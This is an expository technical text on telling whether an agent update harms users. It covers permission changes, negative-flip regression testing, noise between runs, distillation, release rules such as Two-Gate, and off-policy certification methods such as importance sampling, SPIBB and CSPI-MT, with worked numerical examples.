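Narrowing an agent's permissions can leave a user worse off. Shi and colleagues call narrowing safe because it only removes permissions, and it is safe in their sense of security, since an attacker who takes over the agent has fewer calls to misuse. But the user whose assistant paid her $80 rent now has to pay it herself, and if she doesn't notice the change, her landlord gets the money late.

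AWS's introduction to Cedar Analysis gives a similar example. A developer tidies the rules of a photo-sharing app by splitting one long rule into three, one of which blocks access to private photos. The analysis reports the new set as "less permissive". The new rules grant no new access, but they stop people from seeing their own private photos.

Adding permissions can also leave someone worse off, even though the agent can still do everything it did before. One reason is that the people who gain from a new permission may not be the people it exposes to harm. Once the assistant can e-mail anyone, it may send strangers messages they don't want or pass colleagues' confidential remarks to a customer. In Progent's default arrangement, the user approves expansions, so neither group has a say.

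New permissions can also leave the user worse off. An assistant that can e-mail only colleagues can't forward her inbox to a stranger, whatever instructions it reads, and the attack rates on undefended agents suggest that this protection is worth having. Other people may treat her differently once they know what her agent can do. A shop that used to send her an invoice, which she checked, may now ask the agent to pay immediately.

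Counting the permitted calls doesn't help either. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) mentions a tool called Quacky that measures how permissive a rule set is by counting what it permits. Suppose the office assistant's user has 5 saved payees out of 1,000 possible payees, and payments are in whole dollars. The old rules allow 5 × 100 = 500 different payments, and the new ones allow 1,000 × 50 = 50,000. The count rises a hundredfold even though the new rules don't allow the rent payment.

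An update may affect a user whose tasks never involve a changed call, even if the model and its instructions stay the same. For example, AWS's checkpoint removes from the agent's tool list any tool that the rules always block. A language model given a different list may behave differently on tasks that never needed the missing tool.

### From changed calls to affected parties

What the comparison does provide is a complete list of changed calls, which the operator can turn into a list of people. For each call, it should ask who requests it, who is on the receiving end, whose money or data it uses, and who else wants the same thing. For the office assistant, the list might begin like this:

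| Changed call | Who can gain | Who can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Removed: deleting events | Colleagues whose meetings the agent deleted by mistake | Users who had it clear out cancelled meetings |
| Added: e-mailing outsiders | Users who deal with customers, and customers who get faster replies | People who receive unwanted messages, and anyone whose confidential information the agent sends out |
| Removed: paying saved payees $51–100 | Users whose agent might have paid a wrong bill | Users who relied on these payments, and payees who now get their money late |
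| Added: paying new payees up to $50 | Users who buy from new shops, and the shops | Users whom a fraudster tricks through the agent |

The last column shows whom to look for, but not how many there are or how much they lose. For removed calls, the operator may already have much of the evidence. It can check which calls that agents made under the old rules would be blocked under the new ones, and for whom. AWS offers a "log only" mode that records whether a rule set would allow or block each call, without enforcing the result.

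If 120 of 10,000 users made a payment of $51–100 to a saved payee last month, those 120 are the first people to ask. Some may lose nothing, because the agent can find another way to do the job. The count will also miss affected users who made no such payment last month, such as someone who makes one a year.

There are no records of the agent making the newly permitted calls, because the old rules blocked them. The operator has to run the new version and observe how it uses them, starting with test accounts, where a badly judged e-mail reaches nobody.

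## Running the old and new versions on the same tasks

Test accounts also let an operator give both versions the same tasks and compare the results one task at a time. This paired test shows which tasks the update fixed and which it broke.

Suppose the operator runs 1,000 tasks. The old version completes 700 of them and the new one completes 780:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
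|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Old version wrong | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The 60 tasks that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong are negative flips. The 140 tasks that the new version fixed are positive flips, for a net gain of 80. As with group A earlier, the two success rates alone don't show how many negative flips there were.

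The measure comes from image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of photo software that makes fewer errors after an update but mislabels pictures it used to get right. The paper defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test samples, which is 6% here. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) applied the measure to language tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied it to updates of large language models. Both later papers also divided by the number of all test samples.

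*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) instead divides by the number of tasks the old version got right, which gives 60 ÷ 700 = 8.6%. This is the chance that a task the old version got right now fails, so it is usually more relevant to existing users. The two rates can differ widely when the old version was weak. In one update that Sheng and Lu studied, the new model failed 248 of the 449 maths problems that the old model had solved. That is 55% of the problems the old model had solved, but only about 5% of the benchmark's 5,000 problems.

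Counting flips misses some changes that users notice. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that a user may have learned to work around a particular mistake, so replacing it with a different one can cause trouble. They therefore also count changes from one wrong answer to another. For tasks with graded results, such as summaries, they measure how often the score falls and by how much.

### Comparing the old version with itself

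The table above assumes that each version gives the same result every time. Suppose instead that the old version always completes 600 of the tasks, never completes 200, and completes each of the other 200 half the time. It still completes about 700 per run. If the operator runs it twice, each of those last 200 tasks has a one in four chance of succeeding the first time and failing the second. About 50 tasks will seem to break and about 50 others will seem to be fixed, although nothing has changed. So 60 negative flips with the new version would be weak evidence of harm.

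The operator should therefore run the old version against itself before it runs the new one. The amount of noise varies a lot between agents:

- *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 desktop-computer tasks. The agent completed 42 tasks every time, 2 in four of the runs and 6 never, so one run would have been almost enough.
- *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in agents' scores to differences between runs of the same configuration.
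- *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers ten runs each of six coding-agent configurations. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and a rise from 31% to 33% in a single run could be luck.

The operator can't just subtract the 50 apparent flips from the 60, because the new version may give inconsistent results on different tasks from the old one. The operator needs to run each task several times with each version and compare the success rates.

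*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) separates real changes from noise with an index from clinical psychology. The index divides a change in a patient's score by the typical size of changes due to measurement error, and treats the change as real if the ratio exceeds 1.96. Cacioli had Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two open models from Meta, answer 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Comparing only one answer per question from each model showed 329 changed results, but the index classed 83 of these as noise. This comparison also missed 179 of the 425 changes that the index classed as real.

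More than 83 of the changes may have been noise. The index uses one margin of error for all questions, which is too narrow for questions that a model gets right half the time. On such a question, the index counts a change from five right answers in ten to seven as real. But two batches of ten answers from an unchanged model would differ by two or more right answers about half the time.

The tools and websites the agent uses can also change between runs. A booking agent may fail the second time because the seat is no longer available. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a way to record the replies an agent received and play them back while a developer changes one component. In its tests on six recorded failures, a full replay reproduced each run identically 20 times. But a recording contains no reply to a call the old version never made, so the operator still needs test accounts or simulated websites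 to test new behaviour.

Stored results for the old version can go out of date. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent that sorts customer-support tickets falls from 93% correct on Monday to 71% on Wednesday because the supplier changed the underlying model without notice. If testers run both versions over the same period, they avoid mistaking the effects of such a change for those of the update.

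### Training a new version to break fewer tasks

Retraining a model can cause negative flips even if only the random starting values change. Yan and colleagues found that two copies of an image-recognition network, ResNet-152, each labelled 78.3% of images correctly but differed on 10.4% of all images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other introduces new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving overall accuracy.

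One remedy is distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs as well as to give right answers. Plain distillation also copies the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore proposed focal distillation, which puts more weight on the examples that the old model got right. For each training example, the new model minimises

ordinary error + (α + β·r) × distance from the old model's output,

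where r is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise, and the developer chooses α and β.

Another remedy is an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose outputs the operator averages. Much of what makes one network's mistakes different from another's cancels out in the average. Yan and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by training the same kind of network twice:

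| Method | New version's error rate | Negative flips, share of all images | Size of new version (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 12 million |
| Ensemble | 25.98% | 1.70% | 187 million |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the flips and added 0.18 points to the error rate. On a second collection, of plants and animals, it added 0.72 points. The ensemble lowered the error rate, but it is about 16 times as large and costs correspondingly more to run. In that test, the old version was also an ensemble, so an operator whose deployed version is a single network can't expect the same result.

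Distillation can reduce negative flips without reducing accuracy. Xie and colleagues replaced BERT, an early language model, with a larger version on seven language tasks. Compared with ordinary training, distillation cut average negative flips from 4.57% to 2.91% and raised average accuracy from 86.1% to 87.3%. But when they replaced BERT with a retrained model of the same size, distillation increased negative flips on two of the seven tasks.

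MUSCLE, the method of Echterhoff and colleagues, uses a compatibility adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fits a general language model to one task, and a developer has to retrain it whenever the general model changes. MUSCLE starts with the new model's adapter and trains it further, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training pulls the adapted model towards the new version when it predicts the right token and towards the old version when it predicts the wrong one. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1. The operator needs both versions during training but runs only one afterwards.

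The only sure way to avoid all flips is to keep the old model, but that also gives up every improvement. Operators that rent a model from another company usually can't retrain it in these ways.

### Predicting which answers will break

An operator that can't prevent flips might try to predict them and send the risky requests to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested this in August 2026 on five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of open models. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. They treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. The tasks came from two multiple-choice tests, two sets of maths problems and two sets of programming problems.

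Some of the tested warning signals use one model. These include its confidence (the probability it gives its own answer), the gap between its two highest-scoring options, and how widely its attention spreads over the text. Others compare the two models, for example by how much less probability one gives an answer than the other does, or by how much their internal representations of the same text differ.

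Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen broken answer as riskier than a randomly chosen intact one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then checked whether adding the signal to the new model's confidence improved the prediction. The best signal depended on the kind of task:

- On the larger multiple-choice test, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and the other single-model signals rarely added anything.
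- On the harder maths problems and on programming, signals that compare the probabilities under the two models helped most often.

Even within one set of tasks, the same signal could help with one update and hurt with another. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, adding the difference in probability raised the score by 0.215 for the Gemma update and lowered it by 0.112 for the Mistral update. Those results are based on only 17 and 10 negative flips, respectively, so chance may explain part of the contrast.

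Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence captures most of the risk in a multiple-choice answer because the answer is a single decision. A model can write a whole program fluently and with high confidence, but the program can still fail because of one line. This hypothesis doesn't explain why updates differ on the same tasks.

These scores cover only questions that the old model answered correctly, and an operator usually can't tell which those are in live use. Across all answers on the larger multiple-choice test, confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63. Confidence is also low on questions that both models get wrong, where going back to the old model doesn't help.

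Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. In the best of three cases, this repaired 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, using the comparison signals to choose requests repaired 27% and 31% of the flips, but accuracy fell slightly or stayed the same because the old model failed on some requests that the new one would have got right. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so an operator choosing in advance might do worse.

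### The Two-Gate rule

The operator also has to decide how many broken tasks to accept in return for the fixed ones. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a release process that promotes or rejects each candidate version based on how many tasks the candidate fixes and how many it breaks. The process counts these on the tasks used to develop the candidate, where a new version is likely to look better than it would on fresh tasks.

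Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a rule with a guarantee. A harness is everything around the model, such as its prompts, tools and code. In their setting, the agent proposes changes to its own harness after failures while the model stays fixed. Each task earns a reward between 0 and 1, and three quantities describe a proposed change:

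- Z is the old version's failure rate.
- L is the amount that improvement on failed tasks adds to the average reward over all tasks.
- D is the average size of the change, up or down, in expected reward on formerly successful tasks.

Because results vary between runs, a task that fails a quarter of the time counts one quarter towards the failed tasks and three quarters towards the successful ones. In the worst case, every change on the successful tasks is a loss, so

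net gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

If the old version fails on 20% of tasks and the new one raises the average reward on those tasks by 0.3, then L = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If D is at most 0.05, the loss from the successful tasks is at most 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the net gain is at least 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02.

For the 1,000 tasks from the start of this section, with no variation between runs, L is 140 ÷ 1,000 = 0.14. D, the negative flip rate among tasks the old version got right, is 60 ÷ 700 ≈ 0.0857. The formula gives 0.14 − 0.7 × 0.0857 ≈ 0.08, which matches the net gain in the table.

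In practice, the operator only has estimates. The Two-Gate rule accepts a change if the estimate of L is at least a threshold τ, the estimate of D is at most a cap δ, and

τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0.

Here Z is also an estimate, and each ε is the margin of error for the quantity in its subscript. The left-hand side is the guaranteed net gain, and the operator sets the risk of accepting a change that falls short of it.

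Margins of 0.01 each reduce the guaranteed gain from 0.02 to 0.0014 when τ = 0.06, δ = 0.05 and Z = 0.2. Estimating the failure rate alone to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 independent tasks, according to the formula that Cai and colleagues use.

Noise also inflates the estimate of D, because random gains and losses both count as change. Take the old version that completes 200 of its 1,000 tasks half the time. If the operator runs it against itself once per task, the estimate will average about 0.07, so an identical copy would usually fail a cap of 0.05. More runs per task reduce this error.

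Cai and colleagues tried a version of the approach on data-science programming problems. Of 288 candidate changes, only two passed validation on 48 tasks per setting. Repeated runs on other tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of the candidates met the same targets, depending on how the agent generated them. One rejected candidate raised the success rate on those tasks by at least 5.6 points, with 95% confidence. The trial shows that a cautious test can reject many good updates when it has little data. It does not test the guarantee, because its targets, a gain of 0.05 and a cap of 0.50, ensure a positive net gain only if the old version fails more than 90% of the time.

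### Accumulation and the ceiling

When an operator applies the Two-Gate rule repeatedly, the guaranteed gains add up. Five accepted updates with a guaranteed gain of 0.02 each give a total gain of at least 0.10, with a probability that the operator sets for the whole series. This accumulation theorem requires the mix of tasks and the scoring method to stay the same and the operator to collect fresh data after each accepted update, but the updates don't have to be independent. The risks of error also add up, so each update in a long series has to meet a stricter standard.

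The rule also has a performance ceiling. Suppose an agent already succeeds on 96% of its tasks and the cap is 0.05. Fixing every remaining failure would add only 0.04, but the rule allows for a possible loss of 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048 on the successful tasks. It must therefore reject every update, including one that fixes all the failures and breaks nothing. In general, the rule can validate an improvement only while the old version's average reward is below

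1 − (1 − Z)δ − (an allowance for measurement error).

The test imposes this ceiling, and the agent may still be able to improve beyond it. Cai and colleagues propose the measured-margin rule, which subtracts the candidate's own measured losses, plus a margin of error, instead of the largest loss the cap permits. An update that breaks very little can then pass above the old ceiling. But as the remaining gains shrink, the operator needs more runs to tell them from noise.

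### Average reward and individual users

Both rules guarantee a higher average reward, but neither ensures that no user is left worse off. The update in the three-group example, which raised the overall average by 6.2 points but lowered group C's by ten, could easily pass. Suppose each of the 10,000 users has one task, no task breaks in groups A and B, and none gets fixed in C. The update fixes 720 tasks, so L is 0.072. It breaks 100 of the 7,100 tasks that used to succeed, so D is about 0.014, well below a cap of 0.05. Ignoring measurement error, the rule guarantees a net gain of at least 0.072 − 0.71 × 0.05 = 0.0365.

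Cai and colleagues calculate that if a group accounts for a share w of the formerly successful tasks, its average reward on those tasks can fall by as much as δ ÷ w. With a cap of δ = 0.05, a group with a 10% share can lose half its reward on those tasks, and a group with a 5% share can lose all of it. If the same group loses with every update, its losses can accumulate, as can everyone else's gains.

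A stricter version caps the average change among the most affected tasks, such as the worst 10%. This also limits the average change for any group that accounts for at least 10% of the tasks, but it can require about ten times as much data. It doesn't guarantee the same limit for smaller groups or individuals.

### Regrouping flips by user

To find out who loses, the operator can record whose task each one is and regroup the flips by person. Suppose the 1,000 tasks come from 100 users with ten tasks each, and the old version completed seven of each user's ten. The same 60 broken and 140 fixed tasks could fall in very different ways:

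| Case | Users | Broken tasks, each | Fixed tasks, each | Tasks completed, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 60 | 1 | 2 | 7 → 8 |
| | 20 | 0 | 1 | 7 → 8 |
| | 20 | 0 | 0 | 7 → 7 |
| Concentrated | 10 | 6 | 0 | 7 → 1 |
| | 70 | 0 | 2 | 7 → 9 |
| | 20 | 0 | 0 | 7 → 7 |

If the flips are spread out, no user completes fewer tasks than before, but if they are concentrated, ten users lose almost everything the agent did for them. The negative flip rate is 6% in both cases, and every other figure that ignores which user each task belongs to is also the same in both.

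Many test tasks don't come from any particular user, so the operator can sort them by type and weight the result for each type by its share of a given user's tasks. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 did worse than its predecessor in physics but better in law, economics and psychology, while a Qwen update did worse in law and better in the other three. Suppose an update lowers the success rate by 4 points in physics and raises it by 5 in economics. A user who asks 90% physics questions and 10% economics questions can expect a change of 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 5 = −3.1 points. This estimate holds only if her physics questions resemble the ones in the test.

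Counting tasks treats them all as equally important. If an update fixes two of a user's summarizing tasks but stops the agent from paying her rent, more of her tasks work than before, but she is probably worse off. The operator can ask users which tasks matter most to them, weight changes in results accordingly, and list separately any broken task that a user said she relied on.

The test should also record outcomes for people who don't use the agent, such as patients who phone the clinic, and group those outcomes by role.

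With only ten tasks per user, many of the users who seem worse off will seem so only by chance. If the old version completes each of a user's tasks 70% of the time, and it is run twice on all ten, the number of tasks it completes will differ by two or more about half the time. The operator can rerun the tasks of everyone who seems worse off and judge the loss from the new runs alone, because the runs used to identify these users will exaggerate it.

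## Certifying a new policy from logged data

An operator can also assess a new policy using logs of the old one. These logs cover real users' tasks, and no user is exposed to the new policy during the assessment. But the old policy chose the logged actions, so the logs contain too few of the actions that the new policy would tend to take.

To correct for this, the operator needs to know what the agent had observed before each recorded decision, which action it took, the probability with which the old policy chose that action, and the reward that followed. If the log doesn't include the probability, the operator can estimate it by running the old version many times on the same context, if that version is still available.

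### Importance sampling

Suppose a shopping agent often gets vague requests such as "more printer paper". It can order at once or ask a question first. The reward is 1 if the user ends up with the right item and 0 otherwise. The old policy asks first 30% of the time, and a proposed policy would ask 70% of the time. The operator has 1,000 records:

| Action | Old probability | New probability | Records | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
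|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order at once | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.3 | 700 | 483 | 3/7 | 207 |
| Ask first | 0.3 | 0.7 | 300 | 237 | 7/3 | 553 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 720 | | 760 |

The new policy would ask a question 7/3 times as often as the old one, so each success that followed a question gets a weight of 7/3. Each success that followed an immediate order gets a weight of 3/7. The weighted successes add up to 760, so the estimated success rate is 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the old policy.

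In general, let π₀(a) and π(a) be the probabilities that the old and new policies choose action a, and let r(a) be the average reward after that action. The expected weighted reward in the log is

Σ π₀(a) × (π(a) ÷ π₀(a)) × r(a) = Σ π(a) × r(a) = ρ(π),

where the sums run over all actions. The old probability cancels out, which leaves the new policy's expected reward. This method is importance sampling, and the ratio π(a) ÷ π₀(a) is the importance weight. For a task with several steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step.

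The weights make the estimate noisier. Each record in the example counts as 0, 3/7 or 7/3, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Running the new policy directly would give results of 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. The operator therefore needs more than four times as many logged tasks as direct runs to get an equally precise estimate.

### High-confidence policy improvement

A release rule based on this estimate comes from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The operator chooses a minimum performance, usually an estimate of the old policy's, and a risk of error δ. The procedure then has four steps:

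1. Divide the recorded episodes (complete tasks) into a fifth for searching and four-fifths for testing.
2. Use the smaller part to choose one candidate policy that looks good and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the larger part to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is at least the minimum. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

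The split matters because a search through many policies tends to find one that did well by chance in the episodes searched. If an operator runs 20 independent tests of bad policies, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing the policy, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. When there are few episodes, the operator can also limit the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, which keeps the candidate from moving far from the old policy on weak evidence.

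Suppose the shopping agent's operator has 2,000 test episodes, with a weighted mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error is 0.9 ÷ √2,000 ≈ 0.020. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.76 − 1.645 × 0.020 ≈ 0.727, which is above the minimum of 0.72, so the candidate passes. With only 200 test episodes, the standard error is 0.064 and the lower bound falls to about 0.655, so the candidate fails even though its estimated performance is the same.

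Failing the test is therefore weak evidence against a policy. If the candidate's true success rate were 0.76, it would pass about 63% of the time with 2,000 test episodes and about 15% of the time with 200. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, for arbitrary programs, any automated check that always finishes and never accepts an update that isn't an improvement must reject some updates that are. Thomas and colleagues require less of their procedure, which allows a risk δ of passing a bad policy and doesn't guarantee finding a good one.

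### Three ways to compute the bound

The calculation above uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the mean of the weighted returns is roughly normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues compare this test with two alternatives.

A concentration inequality avoids the assumption of normality. It requires only that the weighted returns are independent, are never negative and have the same expected value. It replaces every weighted return above a cap c with c, so that a few huge weights can't dominate, and computes

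mean − s × √(2 ln(2/δ) ÷ n) − 7c ln(2/δ) ÷ (3(n − 1)),

where n is the number of episodes and the mean and standard deviation s are those of the capped returns. Capping can only lower the mean, so the bound remains valid. The procedure sets aside a twentieth of the test data to choose c.

The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded returns and calculates the mean of each to estimate how much the mean varies. Thomas and colleagues use a version that corrects for skewed data.

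They tested all three bounds on artificial data with occasional very large values, as weighted returns often have, and allowed a 5% error rate:

| Bound | Error rate on the artificial data | Bound for the shopping agent, 2,000 test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | Zero in all trials | 0.69 (fails) |
| t-test | Below 5% with few samples, near 5% with many | 0.727 (passes) |
| Bootstrap | About 5% throughout | About 0.73 (passes) |

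The concentration inequality would need nearly 5,000 test episodes to pass the same candidate, while the t-test needs about 1,370. The t-test and the bootstrap can exceed the allowed error rate on some data, so Thomas and colleagues call methods that use them "semi-safe".

The experiments covered a small grid, a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and an advertising task based on data from a Fortune 20 company. On the car task, the concentration inequality could certify an improvement with 900 episodes, or 400 when the search used mixtures with the old policy. A repeated version of the procedure with the bootstrap needed as few as 50 episodes. It wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases on the car task and never on the other two. However, the repeated procedure reuses old test data, so even with the concentration inequality in place of the bootstrap,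 its guarantee is exact only until the first change of policy.

The procedure ignores that the minimum is also an estimate. If the 0.72 comes from 2,000 episodes, its standard error is about 0.01. The operator can account for this error by estimating the difference between the policies directly, multiplying each reward by its weight minus 1 and averaging the results. In the example, the average difference is 0.04 with a standard deviation of about 0.76. With 2,000 episodes, the lower bound on the gain is about 0.012, so the candidate still passes.

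### Baseline bootstrapping

Importance sampling can test a candidate from any source. Baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, instead restricts what the new policy may change. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often the log contains each pair of a state and an action. A state is the situation in which the agent chooses. If a pair occurs fewer than N∧ times, the new policy must choose that action in that state exactly as often as the old one did:

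π(a|x) = π₀(a|x) if the count of (x, a) is below N∧.

Suppose that in some state the old policy chose three actions with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the log contains 60, 30 and 10 examples of them. With a threshold of 20 examples, the new policy must keep choosing the third action 10% of the time. It can give the other 90% to whichever of the first two actions looks better in a model of the environment estimated from the log.

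The paper's main theorem bounds the possible loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true expected return is no more than ζ below the old one's, where

ζ = (4V ÷ (1 − γ)) × √((2 ÷ N∧) × ln(2·|X|·|A|·2^|X| ÷ δ)) − (ρ̂(π) − ρ̂(π₀)).

V is the largest possible size of a return, and γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards. |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. ρ̂(π) and ρ̂(π₀) are the two policies' expected returns in the estimated model, so a larger predicted gain reduces ζ. A higher threshold reduces the first term but leaves the new policy less room to improve.

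The theorem shows whether each quantity raises or lowers the risk, but its bound is too loose to give an operator useful assurance at realistic thresholds. One of the paper's experiments uses a grid of 25 states with 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With a threshold of N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128, so the theorem would permit a loss of more than 100 even though no loss can exceed 1. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million.

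Laroche and colleagues tested whether SPIBB is safe in practice by generating 100,000 random logs for each test setting and training policies on them. They reported the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs. On the grid, the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the average but often produced disastrous policies, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the log. SPIBB's worst runs scored at least as well as the old policy, except for slight losses with a low threshold and only 10 recorded episodes.

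In randomly generated environments with 50 states, SPIBB was the only method whose worst runs were safe when the old policy was already very good. When the old policy was bad, SPIBB was too conservative with small logs, and simpler methods did better. On the grid, high-confidence policy improvement was also nearly safe, but the reported results use δ = 0.9, which nominally allows a 90% risk of error.

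A neural-network version of SPIBB steered a simulated helicopter. Exact states rarely recur in that task, so it counted similar states instead. Ordinary training on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps produced policies that performed worse on average than the old one. SPIBB improved average performance at any threshold of 1 or more, and the worst tenth of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

The "worst runs" in these experiments come from unlucky logs. They don't measure results for the worst-off users.

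### Softer limits and unknown old policies

SPIBB allows either any change to an action's probability or none. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, give each state a budget ε for changes and charge more for changing actions that the log rarely contains:

Σ e(x, a) × |π(a|x) − π₀(a|x)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over actions and e(x, a) measures the uncertainty about a pair. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, one of their formulas gives e ≈ 0.91 for a pair seen 20 times and 0.09 for a pair seen 2,000 times. A budget of 0.1 then lets the new policy shift about 55 percentage points between two common actions, but only 10 points from a common action to a rare one.

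Nadjahi and colleagues describe the method as provably safe. One of their theorems limits the loss in every state to εV ÷ (1 − γ) if the new policy's choices are at least as good as the old one's in every state of the estimated model. With V = 1 and γ = 0.95, a budget of ε = 0.1 gives a limit of 2, which again exceeds any possible loss. A second theorem replaces the condition on the estimated model with an assumption about the true environment that an operator usually can't check.

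These methods need the old policy's action probabilities, which *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) lists as a limit on SPIBB's guarantee. An operator may not know these probabilities if, for example, human staff made some of the recorded choices. The variant by Simão and colleagues estimates the old policy from how often each action follows each state in the log. It still guarantees performance relative to the true old policy, with an allowance for the estimation error.

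### Testing several candidates with CSPI-MT

Using a fifth of the data to choose a single candidate policy can waste the rest if the choice is unlucky. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) tests several candidates at once. It applies to policies that treat everyone whose score is at or above a cutoff. An operator could use it to decide which users should get a new version, based on a score that predicts how much each user would benefit.

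The logs must include people with both versions, and each kind of user must have had some chance of getting either. A randomised trial provides this. Cho and colleagues combine importance weights with a model that predicts outcomes, which reduces the noise. They then use a fifth of the data to pick cutoffs:

- The first is the cutoff most likely to pass the test.
- The method then considers cutoffs with larger estimated gains, and adds each one only if all the chosen cutoffs still seem likely to pass together.

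The operator then tests all the chosen cutoffs at once on the remaining four-fifths of the data. The bounds are a little lower than for a single test, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing any cutoff near the chosen level. Neighbouring cutoffs treat mostly the same people, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together, and the correction accounts for this. If several cutoffs pass, the operator adopts the one with the largest estimated gain, and if none passes, it keeps the old policy. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning the error rate approaches the chosen level as the data grow.

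Cho and colleagues ran 500 simulations at each of several error levels to compare CSPI-MT with versions of high-confidence policy improvement adapted to test differences. At a 5% error level, CSPI-MT found an improvement more than twice as often as the t-test version in two artificial settings, and 50% more often on data from a French trial of job counselling with 33,797 participants. The version based on a concentration inequality never found an improvement, although at least half of the cutoffs were better than the old policy. The artificial settings favoured CSPI-MT because its prediction model had the right form.

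In another test with 2,000 records, the old policy was the best one available. Picking the cutoff with the largest estimated gain, without a safety test, led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. CSPI-MT and the methods compared with it all stayed within the allowed error rate. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses a similar rule, adopting a new policy only if the lower bound on its gain is above zero. The rule's error rate stayed at or below 5% across more than 2,000 simulation runs.

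### Guarantees from human preferences

Many logs contain no reliable reward. People may find it easier to choose the better of two examples of an agent's behaviour than to assign a reward. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents POSTPI, a method that uses such comparisons. For any initial policy and risk δ the operator chooses, the probability that POSTPI returns a policy worse than the initial one under the true reward is at most δ, even though the method never observes that reward.

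Tse and colleagues prove this guarantee and report that POSTPI reliably met it in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated control tasks. An operator would use the currently deployed version as the initial policy. But the guarantee refers to a single true reward, so it can't protect every group when users want different things.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents are harder to certify from logs, partly because their states and actions are text. Almost no long conversation occurs twice, so SPIBB with exact counts would copy the old version nearly everywhere. The same tool call can also follow many different wordings, and the new model will almost never reproduce the old one's exact text. This is a problem for an operator that computes weights from whole outputs. The operator can instead define the action as the tool call, but must then estimate how often each model makes that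 call.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the case where logs come from an unknown mixture of models. It avoids importance weights by training a world model, a simulator that predicts how the environment responds, and running the new agent inside it. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

Other work brings safety tests or limits on change to language models:

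- Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, follow the same sequence as high-confidence policy improvement. They split the data, train a candidate and return "No Solution Found" if it fails a safety test.
- Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from a safe old policy to calculate how far an untested one may depart from it within a risk limit that the user sets. The guarantee holds for finite samples, and the experiments include answering questions in natural language. The method is meant for cautious exploration after release.
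- *InvEvolve* (2026) has a language model write rules for managing a shop's inventory. A new rule replaces the current one only if tests on replayed data show, with high confidence, that it is safe relative to a baseline and better than the current rule by a set amount. A further bound allows for differences between the replayed data and live use.

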